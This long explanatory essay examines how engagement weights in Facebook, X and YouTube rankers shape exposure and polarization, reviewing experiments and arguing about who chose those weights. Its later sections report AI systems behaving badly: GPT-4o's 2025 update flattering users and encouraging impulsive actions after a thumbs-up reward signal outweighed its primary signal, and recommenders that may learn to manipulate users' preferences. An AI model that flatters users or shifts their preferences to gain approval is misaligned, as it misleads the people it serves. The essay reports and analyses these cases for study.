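In a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been 59/0.76, or about 78, without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%. But the experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, and the changes could have affected only about 51 of its 91 days. Allowing for that, the gap without them would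 have been about 32%.

On these figures, Facebook's ordinary ranker would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. The estimate is uncertain because the two research groups defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation could have affected the drop they measured. Their criticism is also evidence that ranking changes exposure, since it suggests that Facebook could cut the untrustworthy share of news views by perhaps a quarter when it wanted to.

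Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is a fair answer to the general point, but readers couldn't have known from it that the system had changed partway through the study.

The argument over the collaboration has continued. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the paper's authors, rejected other critics' claim that this type of research gave companies control over how variables were coded, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

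The measures also complicate the finding on attitudes, because if Facebook's ordinary ranker makes people more hostile, comparing a chronological feed with a temporarily cleaned-up ranked feed could hide some of the effect. Two changes to the weights could have hidden more of it. Facebook had reduced the credit for downstream interactions on civic and health posts that spring, and it planned to set the weight of the angry reaction to zero around October 1, a week after the experiment began. The results are therefore weak evidence about the weights Facebook introduced in 2018.

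A 2023 letter in Science, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, disputed another of the collaboration's exposure results, that Facebook's ranking increases the separation between conservative and liberal news audiences. The letter argued that the evidence doesn't show an overall increase in partisan segregation for the people and period studied.

### Turning X's ranker on and off

Guess and his co-authors turned ranking off, while Gauthier and his co-authors also tested turning it on. They randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

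Turning on the ranker moved some political views to the right. Among people who started with a chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those assigned to the ranked feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

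People who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed did not move back to the left. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in the chronological feed, and turning the ranker off doesn't undo those follows. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

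This could also explain why people who had used Facebook's ranker for years didn't change their views when Guess and his co-authors turned it off, but nobody has tested this there. The explanation isn't certain on X either, because using the chronological feed there required changing the default setting, and people who do that may respond differently to what they see. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

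The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. It also depended on what X's ranker promoted in the summer of 2023, so a ranker that promoted activists on both sides might have moved opinion in both directions or not at all.

### Reordering feeds without the company's help

Researchers can also reorder a feed after a platform has ranked it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, describes a field experiment in which a language model scored political posts for anti-democratic content. A browser extension can then move high-scoring posts down the page before the user sees them.

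Tiziano Piccardi and his co-authors used this method on X and published their results in 2025. Downranking posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes reduced affective polarization after ten days by 2.1 points on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel toward each party. The 2.1-point figure comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the report of a larger experiment that tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X.

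The larger experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and had 9,386 participants, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings. It tested five alternatives. The first raised posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and the second also lowered posts with insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added stories from 95 news sources chosen for credibility and political variety.

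Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 points in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The researchers compare the 1.5-point drop with a national rise of about 0.6 points a year, so it would offset around two and a half years of that rise.

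Two alternatives had significant effects individually: lowering outrage while raising constructive posts (0.042 standard deviations) and adding news (0.044). General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

The evidence for the reduction in polarization is suggestive but not very strong. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The polarization result passed that threshold, whereas the changes in users' experiences and in time spent on X passed the stricter 1% threshold. Still, all five estimates pointed toward less polarization, as did Piccardi's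 result on X.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media with the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but on X it rose by 19 seconds. Part of a ranker's influence on hostility may therefore be avoidable with little or no loss of time spent. However, the experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, so its estimates don't cover phone use.

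These experiments didn't change any platform's engagement weights. The alternative rankers worked with the 30 to 50 items that each service had already placed at the top, apart from the posts they added. If a high comment weight had kept a thoughtful post out of that group, a reranker couldn't bring it back.

### Recommendations on YouTube

Researchers have found less support for the idea that YouTube's recommender leads ordinary viewers to extreme politics. Milli and her co-authors cite studies showing that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Gauthier and his co-authors report that earlier work on YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender mostly shows people views like their own.

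In experiments on YouTube recommendations that Naijia Liu and co-authors published in 2025, short-term exposure to a filter bubble had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues group this work with laboratory studies of simulated platforms, whose findings they consider inconclusive and possibly a poor guide to everyday use. A short experiment can rule out a large immediate effect of slanted recommendations, but it can't measure the effect of following them for a year.

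The results on X also complicate the evidence about subscriptions. If a viewer finds a channel through a recommendation and subscribes, later visits through the subscription look like the viewer's own choice. A study that counts only the current source of each visit would miss that the recommender first led the viewer to the channel. Visits through subscriptions are therefore weak evidence that YouTube's recommender has no influence, though this doesn't show that it radicalizes people.

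### Why feeds can change while opinions don't

The Twitter audit measured how people felt about their political opponents right after reading a particular tweet, while the Facebook experiment measured people's general attitudes weeks later. These results don't contradict each other, because a tweet can annoy someone without changing their general attitude toward the other side.

One feed also supplies only part of what people learn about politics. Suppose a person gets a fifth of her political information from Facebook, and a new ranking replaces a quarter of that fifth, or 5% of the total. If replacing all her political information would change her attitudes by half a standard deviation, and the effect is proportional, replacing 5% would change them by 0.025 standard deviations.

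The Facebook experiment could reliably detect effects on affective polarization only if they were about 0.03 standard deviations or larger. It would probably have missed a change of 0.025, or the 0.027 that Stray and his co-authors found with their alternative rankers. Its finding of "no significant effect" therefore means that any effect on an individual over a few months was probably small.

Small effects don't necessarily accumulate, because people may adjust to a new feed within weeks and then stop changing. Stray and his co-authors think their six-month experiment captured most of this adjustment, because industry experience suggests that users adapt to a ranking change in about three months. If so, running the same rankers for ten years wouldn't produce twenty times the effect.

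### From one user's feed to everyone's

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small group while everyone else's stayed the same. To see what this leaves out, let Y(a, b) be a person's average hostility toward the other party when her own feed uses ranking a and everyone else's uses ranking b. If a platform replaces an old ranking with a new one for everybody, the total effect is

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)]

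An experiment on individual users estimates the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect on a user of changing everyone else's feeds. It includes the effects of her friends arguing more or less because of what they have seen, and of the pressure on campaigns that Polish and Spanish parties described to Facebook.

Stray and his co-authors expect the second bracket to reinforce the first when a new ranking favors constructive posts, because less polarized users share less polarizing material and politicians would have a reason to be more constructive. This is plausible, but they couldn't measure it. Campaigns might instead learn to write attacks that a classifier mistakes for thoughtful criticism, which would shrink the benefit.

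No published experiment isolates the effect of a single engagement weight across a whole population. Outside researchers can't change a platform's formula, so they compare complete feeds or rearrange what the platform has delivered. Companies can test one weight, but usually on only a small share of users. When Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" ranking for everyone in 2018, it changed many weights together, and no comparable country kept the old ranking. Facebook's internal finding on the angry reaction comes closest to a test of one weight, but it concerned the content people saw rather than their opinions.

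Researchers can change one weight for every user in a simulation. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates users who each have an opinion between −1 and 1, and pieces of content that each have a fixed stance. The recommender chooses content based on what a user has liked, how long the user watched and how popular the content is with others. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the influence of popularity. Watching content changes the user's opinion, which affects their next reaction and, in turn, the next recommendation.

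In a simulation, Davidson and Ye found that giving popularity some weight can reduce polarization. But the simulation can't reproduce the toxicity that Facebook's researchers found among reshares, because it treats a calm explanation and an insult as identical if they take the same stance. Its simulated users also don't write new content to gain reach. The simulation shows that a weight's effect on a population can differ from what one would guess, but it can't predict what would happen on Facebook.

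Meta argues that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, which limits how much of the rise can be blamed on weights. A rise of 0.6 points a year over four decades adds up to 24 points. Facebook began ranking its feed with machine learning around 2011, so if the rise was steady, most of it happened earlier. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization also grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. The later part of the rise could still have new causes.

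A company can therefore be confident that changing its ranker will change what people see, often by a lot, but it has to measure the direction of the change. It can also reasonably expect small effects on some attitudes, especially when a ranker leads people to follow new accounts. Nobody can say with similar confidence whether a particular comment weight has made a country's politics more hostile. A platform could learn more by changing one weight for everyone in randomly selected cities, then tracking what local politicians post and what residents think. Posts from the rest of the country would still reach those cities, so the test would miss part of the effect.

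## In what sense the value decisions were unchosen

Will Oremus, who co-wrote the Washington Post's article on Facebook's reaction weights, thought the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions, made by people for business reasons, "become reified as the status quo". Techdirt quotes him and replies that Facebook did revise the weights. Both are partly right, because the weights changed several times but an angry reaction still earned a post points until late 2020.

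Oremus's remark suggests a larger claim, that engagement weights steered public discourse although nobody chose the direction. The argument for it has five steps:

1. A ranker that uses two signals, such as likes and comments, needs a ratio between them.
2. The two signals go with different kinds of content.
3. The ratio therefore divides attention between those kinds of content.
4. The company picked the ratio for some other reason.
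5. So nobody chose how to divide the attention.

The first three steps are fairly sound. The fourth is only partly true of Facebook, and the conclusion stops being true once the people in charge learn what the ratio does and keep it.

### Why a ranker needs a ratio

However a company uses likes and comments to rank posts, it sets a ratio between them, even if it never writes that ratio down. If it ranks posts by likes alone, comments have a weight of zero. If it ranks by comments and uses likes only to break ties, no number of likes can make up for having one fewer comment. If it fills alternate places in the feed from a list sorted by likes and a list sorted by comments, it has decided that each signal gets half the places.

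Suppose that post A is more likely to draw comments and post B is more likely to draw likes. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of r, A ranks above B when

r > [P(like B) − P(like A)] / [P(comment A) − P(comment B)]

Each such pair of posts has its own threshold. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 10, a weight of 2 would put the comment-heavy post first in 20% of pairs, and a weight of 5 would do so in 50%. An engineer who picks 5 because commenting takes more effort than liking has also chosen to put the comment-heavy post first in half of the pairs, even if she has never thought about it.

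The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in 1953, in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than we do that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

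His reasoning applies directly to demotions. Let a be the cost of demoting a harmless post and b the cost of leaving a harmful one in place. The company does best if it demotes a post when the probability that the post is harmful is above

a / (a + b)

A 50% threshold for demoting a post implies that missing a harmful post is as bad as wrongly demoting a harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 10% implies that missing a harmful post is nine times worse.

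The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A ranker already separates these steps, since its models supply the probabilities and its weights turn them into an order. By Jeffrey's argument, the engineers who build the prediction models may not have to make the value judgment, but whoever sets the weights still does.

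Rudner's argument shows that a number implies a value judgment, but not that anyone consciously made that judgment. A team can act as if a comment were worth 30 likes even if no one on the team believes it is.

### Which posts draw comments

Whether two signals are associated with different kinds of content is an empirical question. Facebook's researchers found that angry reactions were more common on civic and health posts containing misinformation or toxicity. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes a former Fox News social media producer, who said the staff would "intentionally post content that would be divisive" to get comments.

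The link varies, however. People also comment on births and new jobs, and a ranker can greatly weaken the link by predicting friendly replies separately from arguments. Publishers who learn what draws comments can strengthen it.

Correcting one ratio can also disturb another. In 2018, Facebook gave a significant comment and a reshare with text equal weight. Narayanan reports that the company cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to be harmful. The weight of a comment stayed high, so comments gained value relative to reshares. He thinks posts that provoke arguments may have done better as a result, but says that nobody outside the company can know without more internal documents.

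If a ratio favors one signal and that signal is associated with one kind of content, the ratio will tend to move attention toward that content. This claim about attention is narrower than a claim about discourse. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered Hagey and Horwitz by asking, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He may well be right, since experiments have found small or no detectable effects on people's attitudes. But the 2018 weights could still have given angry posts more attention.

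### Facebook's defense that it did choose

The fourth step is that companies picked their ratios for reasons unrelated to the content those ratios favored. Much of Facebook's history supports this. The company based the points for a comment partly on experiments on what makes people post more, and it gave emoji reactions extra weight because they take more effort than a like. Neither reason involved comparing calm political posts with hostile ones.

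But Facebook did choose how to divide attention between friends and publishers. It announced that friends would get more, and its multipliers for closeness served that aim. Its representatives later cited this aim in the company's defense. In Michigan Public (2021), a Facebook official named Potts called the accusation that it promoted inflammatory content "a bit unfounded" and said the company designed its products to increase meaningful experiences.

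Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, objected to critics' claims about the company's motives. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations". In Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, he said Facebook had moved toward meaningful content and away from what is "just crudely engaging". He added that advertisers don't want to appear next to incendiary material, and that several large ones had boycotted the company over hate speech.

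Hagey and Horwitz describe no memo in which anyone at Facebook asked for an angrier feed, but wanting meaningful interaction doesn't determine how many points an insult should get. Frances Haugen told a U.S. Senate hearing in October 2021 that the ranking "didn't care if you bullied someone" in the comments. At least some of Facebook's staff had seen the problem, since the leaked documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a plan to stop bullying comments from counting toward the MSI metric. The published description of that plan doesn't show whether Facebook carried it out.

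### Four meanings of "unchosen"

People who call the effects of a weight unchosen may mean any of four things:

- *Nobody set the number.* LinkedIn's software searched for the best weights, and in YouTube's watch-time ranker the viewers' behavior determined how much each click counted. People still chose what to measure.
- *Somebody set the number for another purpose.* Facebook wanted comments to encourage more posting, and its choice also affected which political posts people saw.
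- *Nobody foresaw the effect.* The company might have chosen differently if it had known.
- *The company avoided the choice by treating unlike signals alike.* Facebook gave the angry face the same weight as the heart, so it didn't have to say which was better.

Several can apply to the same decision, as the next table shows.

| Decision | Who or what set the number | Main purpose | Foreseen effect on public debate | Unlike things counted alike |
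|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time (2012) | Viewers' behavior, in a unit YouTube chose | Happier viewers and growth | None in the published accounts | A minute of news and a minute of music |
| Facebook gives a significant comment 30 points (2018) | The News Feed team | More interaction and more original posts | None in the published account of how the team set the points | Insults and congratulations |
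| Facebook gives every reaction five points | Facebook staff | Reward a stronger response than a like | One employee raised it in late 2017 | Anger and love |
| Facebook gives every reaction 1.5 points (2020) | Facebook staff | Less weight on reactions, without ranking emotions | Researchers had reported it | Anger and love |

The claim that nobody foresaw the effect is most plausible for YouTube. "Bias in Computer Systems" (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) uses the term "emergent bias" for bias that appears only once a system is in use, because its users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed. One example is educational software built around competition but used by students from a less competitive culture. YouTube chose watch time mainly with entertainment in mind and kept it when more people came for news. Narayanan thinks platforms often start with entertainment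 this way and then expand into science, health and politics, where their rankers don't account for standards, such as accuracy, that those fields have developed over a long time.

Facebook's points fit better in another of Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories, technical bias, which can arise when designers try to express a human idea in a form a computer can process. Facebook had to turn "meaningful" into a rule, and chose a minimum of five tokens. An insult could pass that test on the first day, so the problem didn't depend on any later change in how people used Facebook.

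James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped giving priority to engagement would bring people closer together, but that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. His account gives some support to the view that Facebook didn't foresee the harm. That can explain the launch, but it is a much weaker excuse for what the company kept after its researchers had reported the results.

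Treating unlike signals alike is the weakest of the four excuses, because staff have to decide that two signals are similar enough to share a weight. In early 2020, they made that decision again despite evidence against it.

### When Facebook's weights became a knowing choice

Keeping a weight is a knowing choice when someone with the authority to change it knows what it does and has a workable alternative. The warning in late 2017 doesn't clearly establish such a choice, because the people who read it may have had no say over the weight.

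By the fall of 2018, more senior people at Facebook also knew of the problem. BuzzFeed's chief executive had complained to a senior Facebook official, and data scientists who passed on his complaint wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content" (Hagey and Horwitz). One of them later called this "an increasing liability". But the published excerpts don't show the data scientists giving senior managers a tested alternative.

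By early 2020, the company was knowingly choosing how to weight reactions. Researchers had linked the angry face to harmful posts and staff had proposed separate weights, but the company kept the weights equal to avoid ranking emotions. Its use of downstream MSI also became a knowing choice in April 2020, when Zuckerberg made a wider cut conditional on no material loss of MSI. He had an alternative that had worked in early tests on civic and health posts.

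Zuckerberg accepted some spread of false content to keep interactions up, which is different from wanting it to spread. Haugen's account of the decision is harsher than the memo's. She told the U.S. Senate hearing that he refused to remove downstream MSI even in countries at risk of violence if this had "any impact" on the metric. According to the memo, he ruled out the removal only if it caused a material loss in the metric, and Facebook was already making changes in a few such countries.

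In the same testimony, Haugen described another choice that Facebook may have made knowingly. The company had introduced safeguards before the 2020 election, dropped them afterwards and had to bring them back on January 6. She believed it "wanted that growth back", while Facebook had said that the safeguards affected free speech. Whatever its motive, Facebook had just used the safer settings, so it can't easily say that it had no alternative to the old ones.

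### Control over the settings and control over the effects

In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen blamed Facebook's problems on the company's "deliberate choices". At the hearing, she said social media companies have "one hundred percent control over their algorithms" and wanted Congress to make them legally responsible for what they choose to rank highly. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over what their algorithms do.

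They seem to mean different things by control. Facebook can set the weight of a comment to any number, but it can't dictate how users and publishers will respond. Haugen herself testified that these algorithms are very difficult to understand and that they learn biases nobody intended. A company that can change a weight is responsible if it keeps that weight after learning of the harm. Because it has poor control over the effects, it also has reason to look for harm early.

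Narayanan traces the engineers' lack of control to two principles. One is neutrality toward all content, except posts that break the rules or nearly do. The other is that "the algorithm knows best", so engineers should rely on data about users' behavior to decide which content to promote. Each principle makes the other more attractive. Engineers who rely on the data don't need an opinion about what deserves attention, and the data seem a cleaner record of what people want if engineers don't interfere. Facebook could therefore demote a long and growing list of things without a view of what ought to do well.

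He takes the case for neutrality seriously, because people across the political spectrum already accuse platforms of bias. But he objects that a neutral rule still favors people who are good at attracting engagement and those who are already popular. The top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of all tweet views.

The way a company monitors its ranker can have a similar effect. In MIT Technology Review (2021), a former manager named Gade described how his engineers got a notification every few days that a metric such as likes or comments was down. They looked for the cause and checked whether a model needed retraining. If engineers get no similar notification when insults increase, they will keep correcting losses of engagement and leave the insults alone, without anyone having decided that comments matter more than civility.

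Haugen thought managers kept downstream MSI despite the evidence against it because employees' bonuses depended on MSI, and many people would have lost money if it fell. She told the senators that this was "just our interpretation", meaning hers and Horwitz's. The theory is plausible given how technology companies set targets for their teams, but she had no document showing that this was Zuckerberg's reason.

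In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), Nissenbaum discussed the "problem of many hands". When a large group builds a system, each member contributes so little that nobody seems to be at fault, and she warned that accountability can disappear even when the harm is serious. Survey researchers, data scientists, the News Feed team and probably the communications department all influenced Facebook's weights. But the problem largely disappears for the April 2020 decision on downstream MSI, which went to one man.

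### A chronological feed is not neutral

If every set of weights implies a judgment, a company might try to avoid making one by showing posts in chronological order. Haugen told the U.S. Senate hearing that Facebook presents a false choice between engagement-based ranking and a feed full of spam. She preferred feeds "where computers don't regulate what we see".

Narayanan replies that reverse chronological order is an algorithm too. It gives every predicted action a weight of zero and rewards people for posting often. Suppose a user with time to read 30% of her feed follows an activist who posts 20 times a day and a cousin who posts once a day. If she visits at random times, she will see about six of the activist's posts a day and one of the cousin's about every three days. Nobody at the company decided that activists deserve 20 times as much attention as cousins. The objection that nobody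 chose the allocation therefore applies at least as strongly to a chronological feed.

Stray and colleagues argue in their survey of values for recommender systems that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids bad outcomes without also defining good ones, because the software needs an objective. Designers who know that a news recommender shouldn't promote false stories still have to decide which true ones it should select.

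Lars Backstrom remarked that people will exploit any optimization. He also told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful. Both statements are true, but neither helps a company choose between a comment weight of 5 and one of 30. If every formula does some harm, a company has more reason to compare the harms. Facebook's culture may have discouraged the most basic comparison. According to Cameron and colleagues, an employee gave a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", answered "Probably", and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous".

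### How AI safety researchers use the case

Researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, often cite recommender systems as an example of a misspecified objective. The designers give the system a measurable substitute for their goal, and it optimizes the substitute too well. YouTube's early ranker fits this description closely. Its engineers wanted to help people find videos they liked, but they designed it to maximize views, which led to misleading thumbnails.

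*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies usually correct such errors. Staff notice a problem such as clickbait, collect labeled examples of it, and train a model to adjust the ranking. The paper's main criticism is that this process is reactive. It deals with one problem at a time, often after the problem is widespread, and favors problems that designers and their friends can see. The paper also warns that a correction can cause new problems. For example, replacing clicks with time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. It adds that even the designers often can't tell what values their metrics represent.

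Their own paper shows how hard it is to tell from outside. It appeared in July 2021, two months before the Wall Street Journal's report, and called MSI "an explicit proxy for well-being". This was a fair reading of Facebook's public statements, though the paper also noted that Facebook hadn't published any results on well-being. The leaked documents then showed that the team had based the points partly on how many posts people would go on to write.

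Misspecification explains Facebook's launch of MSI better than its later decisions. By April 2020 managers knew about the harm and kept the objective because they also valued what it produced. Stray and colleagues define alignment relative to a principal, the party the system acts for. A ranker can serve its owner fairly well while serving its users badly, and better engineering won't by itself settle whose interests should count. Vendrov and Nixon partly recognize this. Their possible remedies include media pressure and regulation to give companies an incentive to change, as well as better machine learning and better ways for users to express what they want.

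### Do recommenders make people predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a much stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks learns what users like but also changes them to make them more predictable, and pushes them toward extreme political views because people with such views are easier to predict. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he claimed in his BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms were already more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

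Whether a ranker has any reason to change its users depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a moderate video has a 10% chance of a click and an extreme one has a 5% chance. After ten extreme videos, the user's tastes change, and each further extreme video has a 15% chance. Over n recommendations, the expected clicks are

moderate videos only: 0.10n

extreme videos only: 10 × 0.05 + 0.15 × (n − 10) = 0.15n − 1

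The extreme videos get more clicks in total once n is above 20. But a ranker that sorts by the chance of the next click will show the moderate video every time, so the user never changes. A system would favor the extreme videos only if it credited the first ten recommendations with the later clicks.

Facebook's weighted sum mostly scores what a user will do with the post in front of her, so this reason doesn't apply to it. But YouTube credited a suggested video with some of the viewing that followed, and Facebook's engineers have described using reinforcement learning, which can take later rewards into account, to decide when to send notifications. A team that tunes weights by keeping whichever ones bring people back most often may also select weights that change users' tastes, even though the ranker itself doesn't account for later behavior.

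According to CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley found that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences and moods. The experiments used simulated users, so they show what such a system could learn to do, but not that Facebook's or YouTube's ranker has done it.

The best evidence that a real ranker can change people is Gauthier's experiment on X, in which users followed more conservative activists and some of their political views moved to the right. Nobody measured whether these users became easier to predict, or whether the change brought the ranker more clicks. Russell is right that a system can have an incentive to change the people it serves, but his claim that this is already happening on a scale that revives fascism goes far beyond the evidence.

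### A thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar weighting problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. During training, software rates the model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-rated answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of what went wrong, OpenAI writes that the set of signals, "and their relative weighting", shapes how the model behaves.

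The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. An invented example shows how a small weight can do this. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.50 and 0.95. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal has a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when

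0.60 + 0.95w > 0.70 + 0.50w

which is true for any w above about 0.22. The honest answer still has the better primary score, but it no longer gets the better total.

OpenAI added the signal for a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when tested separately. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the company's guidelines for its models discourage flattery, but no test before launch measured it.

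The decision to launch was more deliberate. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI discussed whether to hold the update back on the testers' word alone, launched it, and later described this as "the wrong call". It had chosen to trust the A/B tests, which relied on the same kind of user approval as the new signal.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started, while Facebook took nearly three years to stop rewarding angry-face reactions. This may be partly because a user can recognize flattery in a single conversation, whereas the effect of a reaction weight shows up only in statistics that few people outside the company can see. OpenAI said it would now block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B tests look good. It didn't publish the weights of its reward signals,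 so outsiders can't tell how much influence the thumbs-up button had.

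## Methods for choosing weights deliberately

A company that accepts that its weights carry value judgments still has to arrive at numbers. It can infer what users value from their behavior, ask them, reward posts that opposing groups both like, or let users adjust their own feeds. Lawmakers can also make it explain its choices. Every one of these methods leaves part of the decision to somebody's judgment:

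| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from behavior | Recorded actions and one trusted signal | Probability that a user values an item | Engineers | Which signal to trust |
| Survey model | Answers from a sample of users | A predicted answer for every item | The company and the users it asks | What to ask, and how much the answer counts |
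| Bridging | Reactions from groups that usually disagree | A score for approval across groups | The company | Which divides matter |
| User controls | Users' requests | A changed feed | Users, within limits the company sets | How far a request overrides behavior |
| Disclosure rules | A company's account of its ranker | Public information | Lawmakers, regulators and courts | What the public should know |

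### Inferring value from behavior

Engineers have plenty of data on what users do but very little on whether users were glad they did it. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to infer what Twitter users valued with the help of one signal whose meaning seemed clear, which they call an anchor. Users could click "See less often" on a notification about somebody's tweet, and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value.

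The method treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V. It estimates P(V = 1 | actions), the probability that a user values an item given everything the user did with it. In a simplified version, users value half of all notifications, and only value affects how often they click the button. Then

P(V = 1 | action) = 1 − 0.5 · P(see less | action) / P(see less)

Suppose users click "See less often" on 1% of all notifications, but on only 0.2% of those they reply to. A reply then indicates a 90% chance that the user values the notification.

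This version underestimates the chance of value after a click, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they dismiss it. If they use the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click on, the formula gives a 30% chance of value, as if clicking showed that they didn't want the notification. An early version of the Twitter model had this problem and put the probability of value after a click at 0.316, well below the starting assumption of 0.5.

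Milli and colleagues therefore accounted for the fact that people who click on or open a notification are more likely to use the button. To do this, they needed to know how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. They compared notifications sent at random with ones that Twitter's recommender had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

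That assumption strongly affects the result. Suppose users click on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. The click rate for notifications they value must then be 13%, since 7% and 13% average to 10%. So 13 of every 20 clicks (65%) are on something the user values. If users value a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates put that share at 75%.

The full model estimated the probability of value at 0.652 after a click, 0.836 after a click on a link in the tweet and 0.932 after a reply. It also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was good evidence of value when the user had entered by opening the notification (0.906), but much weaker evidence when the user was already there (0.641).

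The data covered millions of users, but the researchers checked only whether the results looked reasonable, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click. They chose not to report engagement, arguing that one can't use engagement to judge a measure that is supposed to differ from it. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching whether users complain or leave, but they did neither in the paper.

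The figure for replies is a reason for caution because, as the paper notes, people reply to things that make them angry. Somebody who enjoys a quarrel has no reason to click "See less often", so the method will tend to treat an angry reply as strong evidence of value. Another anchor, such as likes, would have other faults, because users also click "Like" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Any anchor based on a user's own reactions also leaves out how a post affects other people.

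### Asking users

By 2015, Facebook was asking users to compare posts. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, by Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, describes a survey that showed people two posts and asked which they would rather see. Staff compared the answers with the ranker's order. If many people preferred other posts to a viral one, such as a hoax, the ranker could lower it despite its many comments and reshares.

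Answers like these are direct evidence about weights. In the earlier example of a family photo, a news report and a political attack, the attack outranks the photo once a comment is worth more than two likes, so a user who prefers the photo to the attack gives evidence for a comment weight below 2. If she also prefers the news report to the photo, which requires a comment weight above 3, no comment weight can produce the order she wants. The company would have to raise the weight on reshares as well, or predict something else about the posts.

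Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that Meta now trains on survey answers. In a random sample of sessions on its video services, Meta asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. It converts the ratings to yes or no and corrects for differences in how likely people are to see the survey or answer it.

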